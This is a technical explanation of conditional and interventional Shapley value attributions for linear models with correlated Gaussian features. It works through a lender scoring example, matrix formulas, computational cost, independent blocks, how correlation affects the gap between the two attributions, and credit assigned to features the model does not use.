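The first two rows are also the interventional attributions of the rewritten models that keep one feature and use the leftover part of the other. The conditional version gives the two orders equal weight. (Using only one order is a separate method, for people who do know which feature comes first.)

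The numbers 2.6 and 2.2 are the slopes an analyst would find by regressing the lender's scores on income alone and on savings alone, respectively. Some methods build their value function from similar regressions, refitting the model to the outcome for each coalition. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* cites a proof that refitting and averaging over the unknown features are equivalent if all the models are optimal. So if the lender's formula is the true regression of the outcome on both features, refitting on income alone also gives 2.6, apart from sampling error.

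Statisticians used this kind of averaging before it was used to explain single predictions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) says that the Shapley value for linear functions was historically used to divide a regression's R², the proportion of variance it explains, among its variables. The lender's scores have a variance of 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 7.4. Income alone explains 2.6² = 6.76 of it, and adding savings explains the remaining 0.64. Savings alone explain 2.2² = 4.84, and adding income explains the remaining 2.56. The averages are 4.66 for income and 2.74 for savings, or 63% and 37% of the variance.

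An attribution describes one applicant and can be negative, unlike these variance shares, which describe the population. Multiplying each applicant's conditional attribution for income by their score minus 50, then averaging over the population, gives income's variance share, 4.66. The same calculation with interventional attributions gives 5.2 for income and 2.2 for savings, which are not the variance shares.

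Rozenfeld is more critical of the conditional attributions. He observes that each order of income and savings gives the causal Shapley values for a world in which the first feature influences the second. The conditional attributions average the two orders, so in his view they introduce spurious causal effects in both directions and treat correlation as causation.

His algebra is right, but every two-player Shapley value averages over both orders by definition, including the one that divides a profit between Ann and Bo. A regression of savings on income predicts savings equally well whether or not income causes them. The causal assumption is needed only to interpret the 2.6 points as the effect of raising the applicant's income.

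Heskes and colleagues make the narrower point that conditional attributions cannot distinguish between causal structures. They construct four causal models of two features with the same joint distribution: the first feature influences the second, the second influences the first, a third factor influences both, or each influences the other. The conditional attributions are identical in all four because the formula contains only the coefficients, the correlation and the two deviations. When the second feature influences the first, or a third factor influences both, changing the first feature would not change the second, but the first still receives credit for what it predicts about the second.

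## Computing conditional attributions for three or more features

With more than two features, the calculation follows the same steps, but the expected deviation of an unknown feature can depend on several known features at once. Aas and colleagues derived the value function v(S) for this case and left the rest to the general Shapley formula. A matrix formula leads directly to the attributions:

φi = βᵀMi(x − μ) = βᵀMiz

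Here βᵀ is the row vector of coefficients, z is the column vector of deviations, and Mi is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. M without a subscript is still the number of features. The formula is the general result of Biccari and colleagues, which requires that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

### Building the matrix

For each coalition S, let P_S be the matrix that turns the deviations of a case into the expected deviations given the known features:

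E[z | z_S] = P_S z

Row j of P_S holds the weights for predicting feature j. If feature j is known, the row has a 1 in column j and zeros elsewhere. If it is unknown, the row holds the coefficients from regressing feature j on the known features. The columns of unknown features contain only zeros, because a prediction cannot use their values.

Chen and colleagues use the test case f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, where the features have means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. When x2 and x3 are known, the prediction of x1 has the form w(x2 + x3) by symmetry. The prediction error must have zero covariance with x2, so 0.5 − w(1 + 0.5) = 0 and w = 1/3.

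| P_S for S = {2, 3} | Weight on z1 | Weight on z2 | Weight on z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of z1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Prediction of z2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of z3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value function is now v(S) = mean output + βᵀP_S z, so feature i adds βᵀ(P_{S∪{i}} − P_S)z when it joins S. Only the difference between the two matrices changes from one coalition to the next. Averaging it with the Shapley weights gives

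Mi = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × (P_{S∪{i}} − P_S)

For x1 in the test case, the result is

| M1 | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of z1 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Prediction of z2 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Prediction of z3 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0 |

Each entry is the average change in one prediction weight when x1 joins the coalition. The top left entry is 1 for any covariance matrix, because z1 has weight 0 in its own prediction before x1 joins and weight 1 afterward. The other diagonal entries are always 0. The conditional attribution is therefore the interventional attribution β1z1 plus the contributions of the off-diagonal entries.

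The 0.22s in the first column add credit to x1 for what it predicts about x2 and x3. The −0.19s in the first row subtract credit for the part of x1 that x2 and x3 had already predicted. Both adjustments also occur with two features.

The entries of −0.03 have no counterpart with two features. If x3 is added first, its weight in the prediction of x2 is 1/2. Adding x1 next gives both features a weight of 1/3, so the weight on x3 falls by 1/6. This happens in one of the six orders, so the average change is −1/36, or about −0.03. The attribution of x1 therefore includes a small term equal to −1/36 times x2's coefficient times x3's value.

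Biccari and colleagues describe the diagonal entry for feature i as its direct effect and the off-diagonal entries as indirect influences. Heskes and colleagues use "direct effect" differently. For the lender's applicant in case A, income's direct effect is 2 by Biccari and colleagues' definition and 1.4 by Heskes and colleagues' definition.

### Other versions of the formula

Chen and colleagues had already published an equivalent formula in 2020, with one matrix for the means and another for the case's values. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, showed that the two matrices are negatives of each other, so one matrix applied to x − μ is enough. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, derived the transposed form, xᵀH(i)β, for features in independent groups with equal correlations within each group.

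Goldwasser and Hooker also point out that the formula holds for all elliptical distributions, including the multivariate t distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian. Their conclusion is correct because the derivation uses only the conditional mean. They instead attribute it to a conditional variance that does not depend on the known values, but the t distribution's conditional variance does depend on them.

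### The attribution matrix

The matrices Mi depend on the covariance matrix and not on the coefficients, so they can serve any linear model with the same features and population. For one fixed model, the row βᵀMi is all that feature i needs. Stacking these rows gives the attribution matrix A, and

φ = Az

With two features of unit variance, A is

| | z1 | z2 |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | β1 + ρβ2/2 | −ρβ1/2 |
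| φ2 | −ρβ2/2 | β2 + ρβ1/2 |

For the lender's model, the rows of the matrix are (2.3, −0.6) and (−0.3, 1.6), the same numbers as in the formulas for any applicant. The matrix for the interventional attributions has the model's coefficients on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Each column of A sums to its feature's coefficient, because the attributions sum to β1z1 + β2z2 + … for every possible case. In the lender's example, the column sums are 2.3 − 0.3 = 2 and −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. Checking these sums is a quick way to catch errors in a computed matrix, but it won't detect wrong covariances.

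For the three-feature test case with all correlations at 0.5, A is

| | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 2.11 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| φ2 | −0.47 | 2.89 | −0.42 |
| φ3 | −0.64 | −0.61 | 3.67 |
| Column sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When every deviation equals 1, the attributions are the row sums, 1.58, 2.00 and 2.42. If x3 is −1 instead, the same matrix gives 2.08, 2.83 and −4.92, compared with interventional attributions of 1, 2 and −3. Computing the second case took nine multiplications and didn't require evaluating any new coalitions.

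The stored matrices can also help reduce sampling error in attributions for nonlinear models. Goldwasser and Hooker approximate such a model around each case with a linear one, whose coefficients are the nonlinear model's gradient at that point. They estimate both models' attributions from the same random sample of coalitions. Since the formula gives the linear model's exact attributions, they can measure the sampling error in its estimate and use that error to correct the nonlinear model's estimate. A has to be rebuilt for each case because the gradient changes, but the Mi can be reused. With correlated features, the correction typically reduced the sampling variance by 51% to 94% for logistic regression on five datasets. For random forests, whose outputs change in steps, the reduction ranged from 1% to 56%.

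### What a feature adds when it joins

The matrix form is convenient for a computer but does not make it obvious why a feature receives a particular amount. Each contribution can also be written as a product of two numbers:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = [Cov(f, Xi | XS) / Var(Xi | XS)] × (xi − E[Xi | xS])

The fraction is a regression slope, the amount the model's output rises per unit of feature i among cases that share the known values. The difference after it is the residual, the part of xi that the known features do not predict.

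The product follows from conditioning on the known values x_S. Given these values, the output f and the feature Xi are still jointly Gaussian because f is a weighted sum of the features, so the two-variable formula for a conditional mean applies. The mean output given x_S is v(S), and the mean output once xi is also known is v(S ∪ {i}). By the formula, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the covariance of f and Xi divided by the variance of Xi, multiplied by xi minus its mean, where the covariance, variance and mean are all conditional on x_S.

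The slope itself has two parts:

slope = βi + the sum, over the features j that remain unknown, of βj × (the slope of xj on xi within the group)

Known features don't enter the slope because they are constant within the group. If feature i joins last, no other feature remains unknown, so the slope is βi. For Gaussian features, the variances and covariances within a group don't depend on the known values, so two cases can differ only in their residuals.

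The test case shows the formula at work. With all correlations at 0.5 and all values at 1, these are the contributions of x1:

| Already known | v before | v after | Slope | Residual | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1/3 |
| x2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| x3 | 4.5 | 5.33 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1/6 |
| x2 and x3 | 5.67 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/3 |

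In the second row, x2 = 1 predicts x1 = 0.5, which leaves a residual of 0.5. Among cases with the same x2, the variance of x1 is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and its covariance with x3 is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Each unit of x1 raises the expected x3 by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so the slope is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.

The weighted average of x1's contributions is 1.58. As more features become known, the slope and the residual both shrink, so x1 contributes ten times as much when it is added first as when it is added last. The same steps give contributions of 4, 1.5, 1.17 and 0.67 for x2, with a weighted average of 2. For x3, the contributions are 4.5, 1.83, 1.67 and 1, with a weighted average of 2.42.

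The supplement to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* gives closed forms for three features, with one correlation between the first two and another between each of these and the third. As an independent check, setting both correlations to 0.5 and the coefficients to 1, 2 and 3 in these formulas reproduces 1.58, 2 and 2.42.

The product form also connects the attributions to shares of variance. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* proves that in a linear Gaussian model, a feature joining a coalition adds

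Cov(f, Xi | XS)² / Var(Xi | XS)

to the explained variance. This is the average of the squared contribution over the population, since the slope is fixed and the average squared residual is the conditional variance. For income in the lender's model, it gives 2.6² × 1 = 6.76 in first place and 2² × 0.64 = 2.56 in second, the same amounts as the earlier regressions.

If the known features determine feature i exactly, its conditional variance is 0 and the slope is undefined, but its contribution is 0 because there is nothing left to learn about it. This happens when a dataset contains the same quantity twice in different units. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* gives the example f = 1,000,000x1 + x2, where x1 is always 1,000,000 times x2. The two features get equal shares of the variance because each determines the other. They get equal conditional attributions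 for the same reason, while the interventional attribution of x1 is a trillion times that of x2.

### The cost of an exact answer

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so 20 features have about a million and 30 have about a billion. (Summing over orders would be far worse, since just ten features can join in 3.6 million orders.)

Chen and colleagues estimate that the exact calculation for all M features takes about M³ × 2^M operations. The factor M³ comes from inverting a covariance matrix for each coalition, and the total assumes that each inverse is reused for every feature. This calculation is needed only once for a given population. After that, each case takes M² multiplications, or 400 for 20 features.

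Updating the conditional covariances as features join a coalition lowers the first factor in the product. When feature i joins S, the covariance of any two remaining features falls by the product of their covariances with i, divided by the variance of i, all conditional on S. This update takes about M² operations per coalition and avoids the inversions. The factor 2^M remains and soon dominates the operation count. *Block-diagonal covariance estimation and application to the Shapley effects in sensitivity analysis* (2019) reports that exact variance shares, which need the same coalitions, require too much computation at around 30 features, even when β and Σ are known.

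Better software has made the calculation practical for somewhat larger problems. Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, regresses a model's predictions on every subset of its features. If the model is linear, these regressions give exactly the v(S) of the Gaussian formula, with sample covariances in place of the true ones. Aanes combines the regressions into one very large sparse system of equations and solves it with sparse-matrix software, rather than fitting them one at a time. This took minutes or seconds, whereas fitting every subset in the R package shapr took hours. In one study it fitted more than two million regressions within minutes, which is about the number of coalitions for 21 features. Another ten features would multiply the work by about a thousand. For larger problems, analysts usually approximate the attributions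 by sampling some of the feature orders.

Special covariance matrices allow much larger exact calculations. Suppose every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. When s features are known, the expected deviation of each unknown feature is

[ρ / (1 − ρ + ρs)] × the sum of the known deviations

The weight depends only on how many features are known, so Kwon and Zou could average over all coalitions of each size algebraically. The calculation then has one term per size instead of one per coalition. They used this method to compute exact attributions for 100 features, which have about 10^30 coalitions.

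Kwon and Zou used these exact values to criticise the Shapley value for giving every coalition size equal weight. In their two-feature examples, the more influential feature is the one that, known alone, brings the expected output closer to the actual output. Conditional Shapley values sometimes rank the other feature higher, more often when the correlation is stronger. This happens for the lender's applicant with average income and savings of 1, whose score is 51. Income alone predicts 50, an error of 1, and savings alone predict 52.2, an error of 1.2. Income is therefore more influential by this criterion, but its conditional attribution is −0.6, compared with 1.6 for savings. The example casts more doubt on the criterion than on the attributions. Learning that the applicant's income is average leaves the expected score at 50, so it is odd to call income the better explanation of a score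 above 50.

### Independent blocks

Features often fall into blocks, with correlations within each block but not across blocks. If the covariance between features in different blocks is exactly zero, computing the conditional attributions separately for each block gives the exact answer.

The proof uses two of Shapley's conditions. Gaussian features with zero covariance are independent, so known features in one block do not help to predict features in another. The value function therefore splits into a sum:

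v(S) = mean output + v_1(S) + v_2(S) + …

Here v_1(S) is the expected total of the terms βjzj in block 1, given the known features of block 1, and likewise for the other blocks. By Shapley's additivity condition, a feature's attribution for the sum is the sum of its attributions for each part. A feature outside block 1 never changes v_1, so by the dummy condition its attribution for v_1 is zero.

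Features outside block 1 do not affect how the block's own features share v_1. Deleting the outside features from every order of the full feature set leaves each order of the block's own features equally often. The average over all orders therefore equals the average over the orders of block 1 alone.

Kwon and Zou prove the result for blocks with equal correlations by counting coalitions. The argument from Shapley's conditions works for any correlations within a block. It also works for nonlinear models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each block, if the blocks are independent. *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* (2018) uses the same structure, under the name "block-additive", to reduce the computation needed for variance shares.

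The block result justifies the earlier shortcut for the test case where only x2 and x3 are correlated. Because x1 is a block of its own, the attributions are (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). Likewise, if the lender added a feature independent of income and savings, the applicant in case A would still have attributions of 1.7 for income and 1.3 for savings, however large the new feature's coefficient was.

Splitting the features into blocks can greatly reduce the number of coalitions. Thirty features in a single block have about a billion coalitions, while six blocks of five have 6 × 32 = 192 in total. The largest block accounts for most of the total, so blocks of 25 and 5 still have about 34 million.

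Two uncorrelated features can still belong to the same block, because a block contains all features connected by a chain of nonzero covariances. Suppose that in the test case x1 and x3 are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with x2. When all values are 1, x1 has a conditional attribution of 1.22. If x3 changes to −1, this falls to 1.00, even though x3 alone carries no information about x1. The attribution changes because x1 and x3 have a correlation of −1/3 when x2 is known, so x3 then helps predict x1.

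Sample covariances are almost never exactly zero in real data, so an analyst who wants to use blocks has to decide which covariances to treat as zero. *Block-diagonal covariance estimation and application to the Shapley effects in sensitivity analysis* describes how to estimate the block structure along with the covariances.

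## How the gap between the two attributions changes with correlation

The gap for a feature is its conditional attribution minus its interventional attribution. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example that fits the common view that the gap grows as features become more correlated. The model is f = x1, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 equals x1 with probability p. The interventional attribution of x2 is 0. For the conditional attribution, suppose x2 = 1. Learning this raises the expected output from ½ to p if x2 joins first and adds nothing if x2 joins second, so x2 receives ½(p − ½). The correlation ρ between the features is 2p − 1, so the gap is ρ/4. The paper concludes that conditional attributions can mislead "especially when the features are highly correlated".

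In this example, the model uses only one of the two features, and the gap grows with correlation. When a model uses both features, the gap can also shrink to zero as the correlation rises.

### One case at different correlations

For two features with variance 1, the gap for feature 1 is (ρ/2)(β2z1 − β1z2), and feature 2 has the same gap with the opposite sign. For a fixed case and model, the gap is proportional to ρ. With the lender's coefficients of 2 and 1, the gap for income is −0.5ρ in case A and 1.5ρ in case B. For the applicant with income 2 and savings 1, the gap is zero at every correlation.

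Biccari and colleagues prove that the Shapley values from two value functions differ by at most the largest difference in any feature's contribution to any coalition. Here, switching from the interventional to the conditional version changes income's contribution by ρβ2z1 if it joins first and by −ρβ1z2 if it joins second. The upper bound on the gap is therefore |ρ| times the larger of |β2z1| and |β1z2|. At ρ = 0.6 the bound is 1.2 points for all three applicants, while their actual gaps are 0.3, 0.9 and 0 points in absolute value. For a given applicant, a stronger correlation always raises the bound (unless both products are zero), but the gap can be smaller because it is the average of the two changes, which can offset each other.

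Sarpong and Commey give the rule that the two versions differ when features are dependent. This holds for almost every applicant, because the applicants with a gap of exactly zero lie on a single line. But small gaps are common. At ρ = 0.6, about 16% of the lender's applicants have a gap of less than 0.1 points.

The two attributions can differ even when features are uncorrelated, although Rozenfeld writes that they give the same results in that case. Suppose z1 is standard normal and the second feature's deviation is z2 = z1² − 1. Their correlation is zero, yet z1 determines z2 exactly. Given z2, z1 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its expected value is still 0. Feature 1 therefore adds β1z1 + β2z2 if it joins first and β1z1 if it joins second, and the gap between its two attributions is β2z2/2. With both coefficients equal to 1 and z1 = 2, the gap is 1.5.

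### The typical gap across the population

The correlation affects both the gap in a given case and how common that case is. With coefficients of (1, 1), the case (1, −1) has a gap of ρ, so the gap grows with the correlation. But deviations at least 2 apart, as in this case, become rarer, falling from 16 in 100 people when the features are independent to about 8 in a million at ρ = 0.9.

To take this into account, we can average over the population. The gap averages to zero, so the useful measure is the root-mean-square gap, the square root of the average squared gap. The average of (β2z1 − β1z2)² is β2² + β1² − 2ρβ1β2, since each squared deviation averages to 1 and the product z1z2 averages to ρ. The root-mean-square gap is therefore

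(|ρ|/2) × √(β1² + β2² − 2ρβ1β2)

| Coefficients | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Limit as ρ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| (2, 1), the lender's model | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

With coefficients of (1, 0), the gap for feature 1 is −ρz2/2. The root-mean-square of z2 is 1 at every correlation, so the root-mean-square gap is ρ/2. The binary example above follows the same pattern.

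With coefficients of (1, 1), the gap is (ρ/2)(z1 − z2), so it is proportional to the difference between the two deviations. A higher correlation increases the factor ρ/2 but typically makes the difference smaller. The root-mean-square gap peaks at about 0.27 when ρ = 2/3, then falls to zero at ρ = 1. Near ρ = 1, the two features have almost the same value, and their coefficients are equal, so both versions give them almost equal credit.

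The peak is not peculiar to equal coefficients. Setting the derivative of the squared formula to zero gives

ρ = (β1² + β2²) / (3β1β2)

The typical gap peaks at a correlation between 0 and 1 when the coefficients have the same sign and the larger is less than about 2.6 times the smaller. Otherwise, the gap rises all the way to ρ = 1. The lender's coefficients meet the condition, and their gap peaks at 0.54 points when ρ is 0.83. Negative correlations need no separate analysis, because reversing the sign of one feature reverses both its coefficient and the correlation without changing any attribution. For example, coefficients (1, 1) at ρ = −0.9 have the same typical gap as (1, −1) at ρ = 0.9.

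In the simulation by Aas and colleagues, the error of the interventional attributions equals the gap between the two attributions, apart from sampling error. Its size therefore depends on the coefficients they chose as well as on the correlation.

### Opposite coefficients and cancelling credit

The gap is largest for coefficients of (1, −1), where the model's output is the difference between two features. Suppose a model scores income growth as this year's income minus last year's, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. Someone with an income of 1.2 this year and 1.0 last year gets a score of 0.2. The interventional attributions are 1.2 for this year's income and −1.0 for last year's, which nearly cancel. The conditional attributions are 0.21 and −0.01.

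These attributions are small because each income alone is a weak predictor of growth. Someone with a high income this year probably had a high income last year too, so learning that this year's income is 1.2 raises the expected score by only (1 − 0.9) × 1.2 = 0.12. If last year's income is already known, learning this year's raises the expected score from −0.1 to 0.2, an increase of 0.3. The attribution to this year's income is the average of the two increases, 0.21.

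More generally, the root-mean-square conditional attribution of a feature can't exceed the standard deviation of the model's output. When a feature joins a coalition, its mean squared contribution equals the variance it newly explains, which is at most the total variance. The attribution averages these contributions over the orders in which features can join, so its root-mean-square value can't exceed the largest of theirs. The interventional attribution has no such limit, because its root-mean-square value is |βi| whatever the correlation. In the growth model at ρ = 0.9, the output has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the root-mean-square attribution of each income is 1 under the interventional version and 0.24 under the conditional version. As ρ approaches 1, the output's standard deviation approaches 0, so the conditional attributions vanish and the gap approaches the size of the interventional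 attributions.

This pattern also appears when we compare two models that give similar scores, such as the lender's model and the rival, 50 + 3z1, at ρ = 0.95. The rival's score minus the lender's is z1 − z2. Shapley attributions are additive, so the difference between the two models' attributions equals the attributions of z1 − z2. The root-mean-square difference between their income attributions is therefore 1 point under the interventional version but only 0.17 points under the conditional version.

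In a related bound from Biccari and colleagues, the conditional attributions of two models differ by at most twice the largest difference between their outputs. With Gaussian features, this bound is infinite for any two linear models with different coefficients, because their outputs can be arbitrarily far apart, though the root-mean-square limit still applies.

### How the number of features changes the gap

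With more features, a weak correlation can have a much larger effect. Suppose every pair of M features has the same correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, and every deviation in the case equals 1. Once s features are known, the expected deviation of each unknown feature is

r(s) = sρ / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

By the additivity condition, we can treat each term βkxk as a separate model and add up the attributions. In the model βkxk, feature k contributes βk(1 − r(s)) if it joins after s others. It is equally likely to join after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of features up to M − 1, so on average it keeps

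βk × [1 − (1/M) × the sum of r(s) over s = 1 to M − 1]

The other M − 1 features share the rest equally, because they are interchangeable in this case. Now let c be the average of the r(s):

c = (1/(M − 1)) × the sum of r(s) over s = 1 to M − 1

Feature k then keeps βk(1 − c + c/M), and each of the others receives βkc/M. Adding the results for all M terms gives

φi = (1 − c)βi + c × the average coefficient

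The interventional attribution here is βi, so the conditional attribution lies a fraction c of the way from βi to the average coefficient. With two features, c equals ρ.

In the three-feature test case by Chen and colleagues, c is 0.58 at ρ = 0.5. Moving each coefficient (1, 2 and 3) 58% of the way to the average of 2 gives 1.58, 2 and 2.42, as before. The attribution of x2 is 2 at every correlation because its coefficient is already the average.

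| Fraction c | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

When ρ = 0.2, one feature predicts another poorly, but many together predict it much better. Four known features with deviations of 1 raise the expected deviation of an unknown feature to 0.5, and 50 raise it to 0.93. In a model with 100 features, most are added when many others are already known, so most of their deviation is already expected. For any positive correlation, c approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

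Kwon and Zou simulated an outcome with 100 features, of which 20 have coefficients falling from 1 to 0.81 and 80 have a coefficient of zero. If a model has exactly these coefficients and every feature is 1 above its mean, the model's output is 18.1 above its mean. At ρ = 0.2, the conditional attribution of the first feature is 0.28 instead of 1. Each unused feature receives 0.16, so the 80 unused features together receive 70% of the 18.1.

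### When weak correlation spreads little credit

One hundred weakly correlated features would very rarely all have a deviation of 1. At ρ = 0.2, the average of the 100 deviations has a standard deviation of 0.46, so an average of 1 is more than two standard deviations from the mean. The individual deviations would also normally be scattered widely around their average.

The effect on more ordinary cases is easiest to see in a model that uses only one feature, f = βx1. If feature 1 joins after s others, the prediction of z1 that it replaces is r(s) times the average of their deviations. Averaging over all orders gives

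φ1 = β × [z1 − c × ((M − 1)/M) × the average deviation of the other features]

With 100 features at ρ = 0.2 and β = 1, the gap is −0.86 if all the deviations are 1, but the root-mean-square gap over the population is only 0.39. The other features' deviations usually average much closer to zero, which leaves little credit to move between features. The root-mean-square gap grows with the number of features, from 0.10 with two to 0.25 with ten, but it never exceeds √ρ, or 0.45.

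Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study the same one-feature model using shares of variance instead of attributions for single cases. They show that if all M features are perfectly dependent, the feature's share falls from β² to β²/M. They call this "correlation distortion", because a user could conclude that the only feature in the formula is unimportant. For equally correlated Gaussian features, we can find the share at any ρ by multiplying φ1 by the output's deviation from its mean and averaging over the population:

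β² × [1 − ρc(M − 1)/M]

With 100 features, feature 1 keeps 83% of the variance at ρ = 0.2, 53% at ρ = 0.5 and 11% at ρ = 0.9, compared with 1% under perfect dependence. On average, a weak correlation therefore shifts little credit away from the only feature the model uses, even though c is already 0.87 at ρ = 0.2.

Unused features receive a larger share of the output's variance when many used features have coefficients of the same sign. The variation that the used features share adds up in the output, while their individual variations partly cancel. With Kwon and Zou's coefficients at ρ = 0.2, the 80 unused features receive about 55% of the variance, compared with 17% for the 99 unused features in the one-feature model with the same correlation and total number of features.

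A weaker correlation can change the attributions more than a stronger one. In the three-feature example from *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, a gene variable and a disease-state variable each have a coefficient of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A third variable has a coefficient of 5. If the third variable is uncorrelated with the other two and every deviation is 1, the conditional attributions are 1, 1 and 5, the same as the interventional ones. Raising its correlation with both to 0.5 changes them to 1.70, 1.70 and 3.60. The correlation of 0.8 does not change the attributions on its own because the two features it links have equal coefficients and equal deviations, while the weaker correlations link features with very different coefficients.

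## Why a feature with a zero coefficient receives conditional credit

Suppose a lender's score depends on income alone, but the lender also records savings. Savings then have a coefficient of zero, so changing an applicant's savings on the form never changes the score, and their interventional attribution is always zero. Setting β2 = 0 in the two-feature formulas gives the conditional attributions:

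φ1 = β1z1 − (ρ/2)β1z2

φ2 = (ρ/2)β1z2

Savings receive credit whenever the two features are correlated and the applicant's savings differ from the mean. All of this credit comes from the order in which savings join first. In that order, knowing savings changes the expected income deviation to ρz2, which moves the expected score by ρβ1z2. If savings join second, they add nothing because income is already known and determines the score.

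Take β1 = 1, ρ = 0.8 and an applicant with income of 0.5 and savings of 1.5:

| | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Savings first | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The applicant's score is half a point above average because their income is above average, but income gets a negative attribution. Savings of 1.5 predict an income of 1.2, and only about 12 in 100 people with such savings earn as little as this applicant.

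The unused feature gets the larger attribution in absolute value whenever the used feature's deviation from its mean lies between zero and the deviation predicted from the unused feature. This happens in a fraction arcsin(|ρ|)/π of cases, which is one in six at ρ = 0.5 and about 30% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, the used feature's attribution also has the opposite sign to its contribution to the score in about 11% of cases.

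An unused feature adds nothing once all the used features are known. In a model with K used features, it comes after all of them in 1/(K + 1) of the orderings, which is half when K = 1 and a tenth when K = 9. An unused feature can therefore receive credit in a larger share of the orderings when the model uses more features.

### Exact copies of a used feature

Suppose the model is f = βx1 and the data also contain k exact copies of x1 that the model ignores. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the matrix formula does not apply, but we can average directly over the orders in which features are added. The first of the k + 1 features to be added determines the output, so it contributes βz1 and the rest contribute nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/(k + 1) of the orders, so x1 receives βz1/(k + 1), and so does each copy. With nine copies, x1 and each unused copy receive a tenth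 of βz1.

Janzing and colleagues argue against conditional attributions using the earlier binary model, f = x1, in which the second feature is a copy of the first. When both features are 1, each gets a conditional attribution of ¼, and when both are 0, each gets −¼.

The Gaussian example with ρ = 0.8 is better for arguing about the principle than an example with two exact copies. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, f = x1 and f = x2 are the same function on all data that can occur, so one could object that saying the model "uses" x1 is only a matter of notation. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines a feature as structurally important if no function of the other features reproduces the best prediction, and by that definition neither copy is important. The objection does not apply at ρ = 0.8, where x1 and x2 differ for practically everyone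 and the unused feature still gets credit.

When the model has other correlated features, a copy also takes credit from them. In the running example, the score is 50 + 2z1 + z2 with ρ = 0.6. Adding an unused copy of income changes the attributions in case A as follows:

| | Income | Copy of income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional, no copy | 1.7 | | 1.3 |
| Conditional, with the copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

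Savings now join before both versions of income in a third of the orders instead of half. They add 2.2 in those orders and 0.4 in the others, which averages to 1. The two versions of income together get 2, up from 1.7, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

### Features outside the model

An analyst can add any recorded variable to a linear model as a feature by giving it a coefficient of zero. Chen and colleagues did this with American health survey data (NHANES) on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). They computed conditional attributions with the Gaussian formula, once for the model's four features and once with BMI as a fifth. BMI received credit in the second calculation, and the other features became relatively less important.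 BMI had no importance in the interventional attributions.

If a model uses only one feature, that feature's root-mean-square attribution is |β1| when no other features are included in the attribution. By the two-feature formula, adding an unused feature with correlation ρ reduces it to |β1| × √(1 − 3ρ²/4). At ρ = 0.8 and β1 = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.72, and the unused feature has a root-mean-square attribution of 0.4. An individual's attribution can still rise. If the model uses income but not savings, an applicant with a standardized income of 1 and savings of −1 gets 1.4 for income, because savings that low predict a below-average income.

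Conditional attributions are therefore incomplete without the full list of features, including the unused ones. Two analysts with the same model, population and applicant can report different attributions for income because only one of them listed savings, which has a zero coefficient. Adding a zero-coefficient feature doesn't change the interventional attributions of the other features.

### The share of variance

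An unused feature also receives credit when Shapley values divide up the output's variance. Statisticians call these shares Shapley effects. For f = x1 with two features of unit variance and correlation ρ, the unused feature explains ρ² of the variance if it is added first and nothing more if it is added second. Averaging the two orders gives it ρ²/2 and leaves 1 − ρ²/2 for the used feature. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* reports the same result, though the covariance matrix printed there has zeros on its diagonal instead of ones. At ρ = 0.8, the unused feature gets 32% of the variance.

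Verdinelli and Wasserman consider a more extreme case, with d identical features of which the model uses all but one, each with coefficient γ. The output is γ(d − 1) times the common value, so its variance is γ²(d − 1)² if the features have unit variance. All d features get equal credit, so the unused feature gets γ²(d − 1)²/d. The paper gives this share as γ²d², which can't be right because it exceeds the total variance, but the credit can still be large, as the paper claims.

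### When the credit disappears

With two Gaussian features, an unused feature gets zero credit in any case where its value equals its mean, but it gets zero credit in every case only if it is uncorrelated with the used feature.

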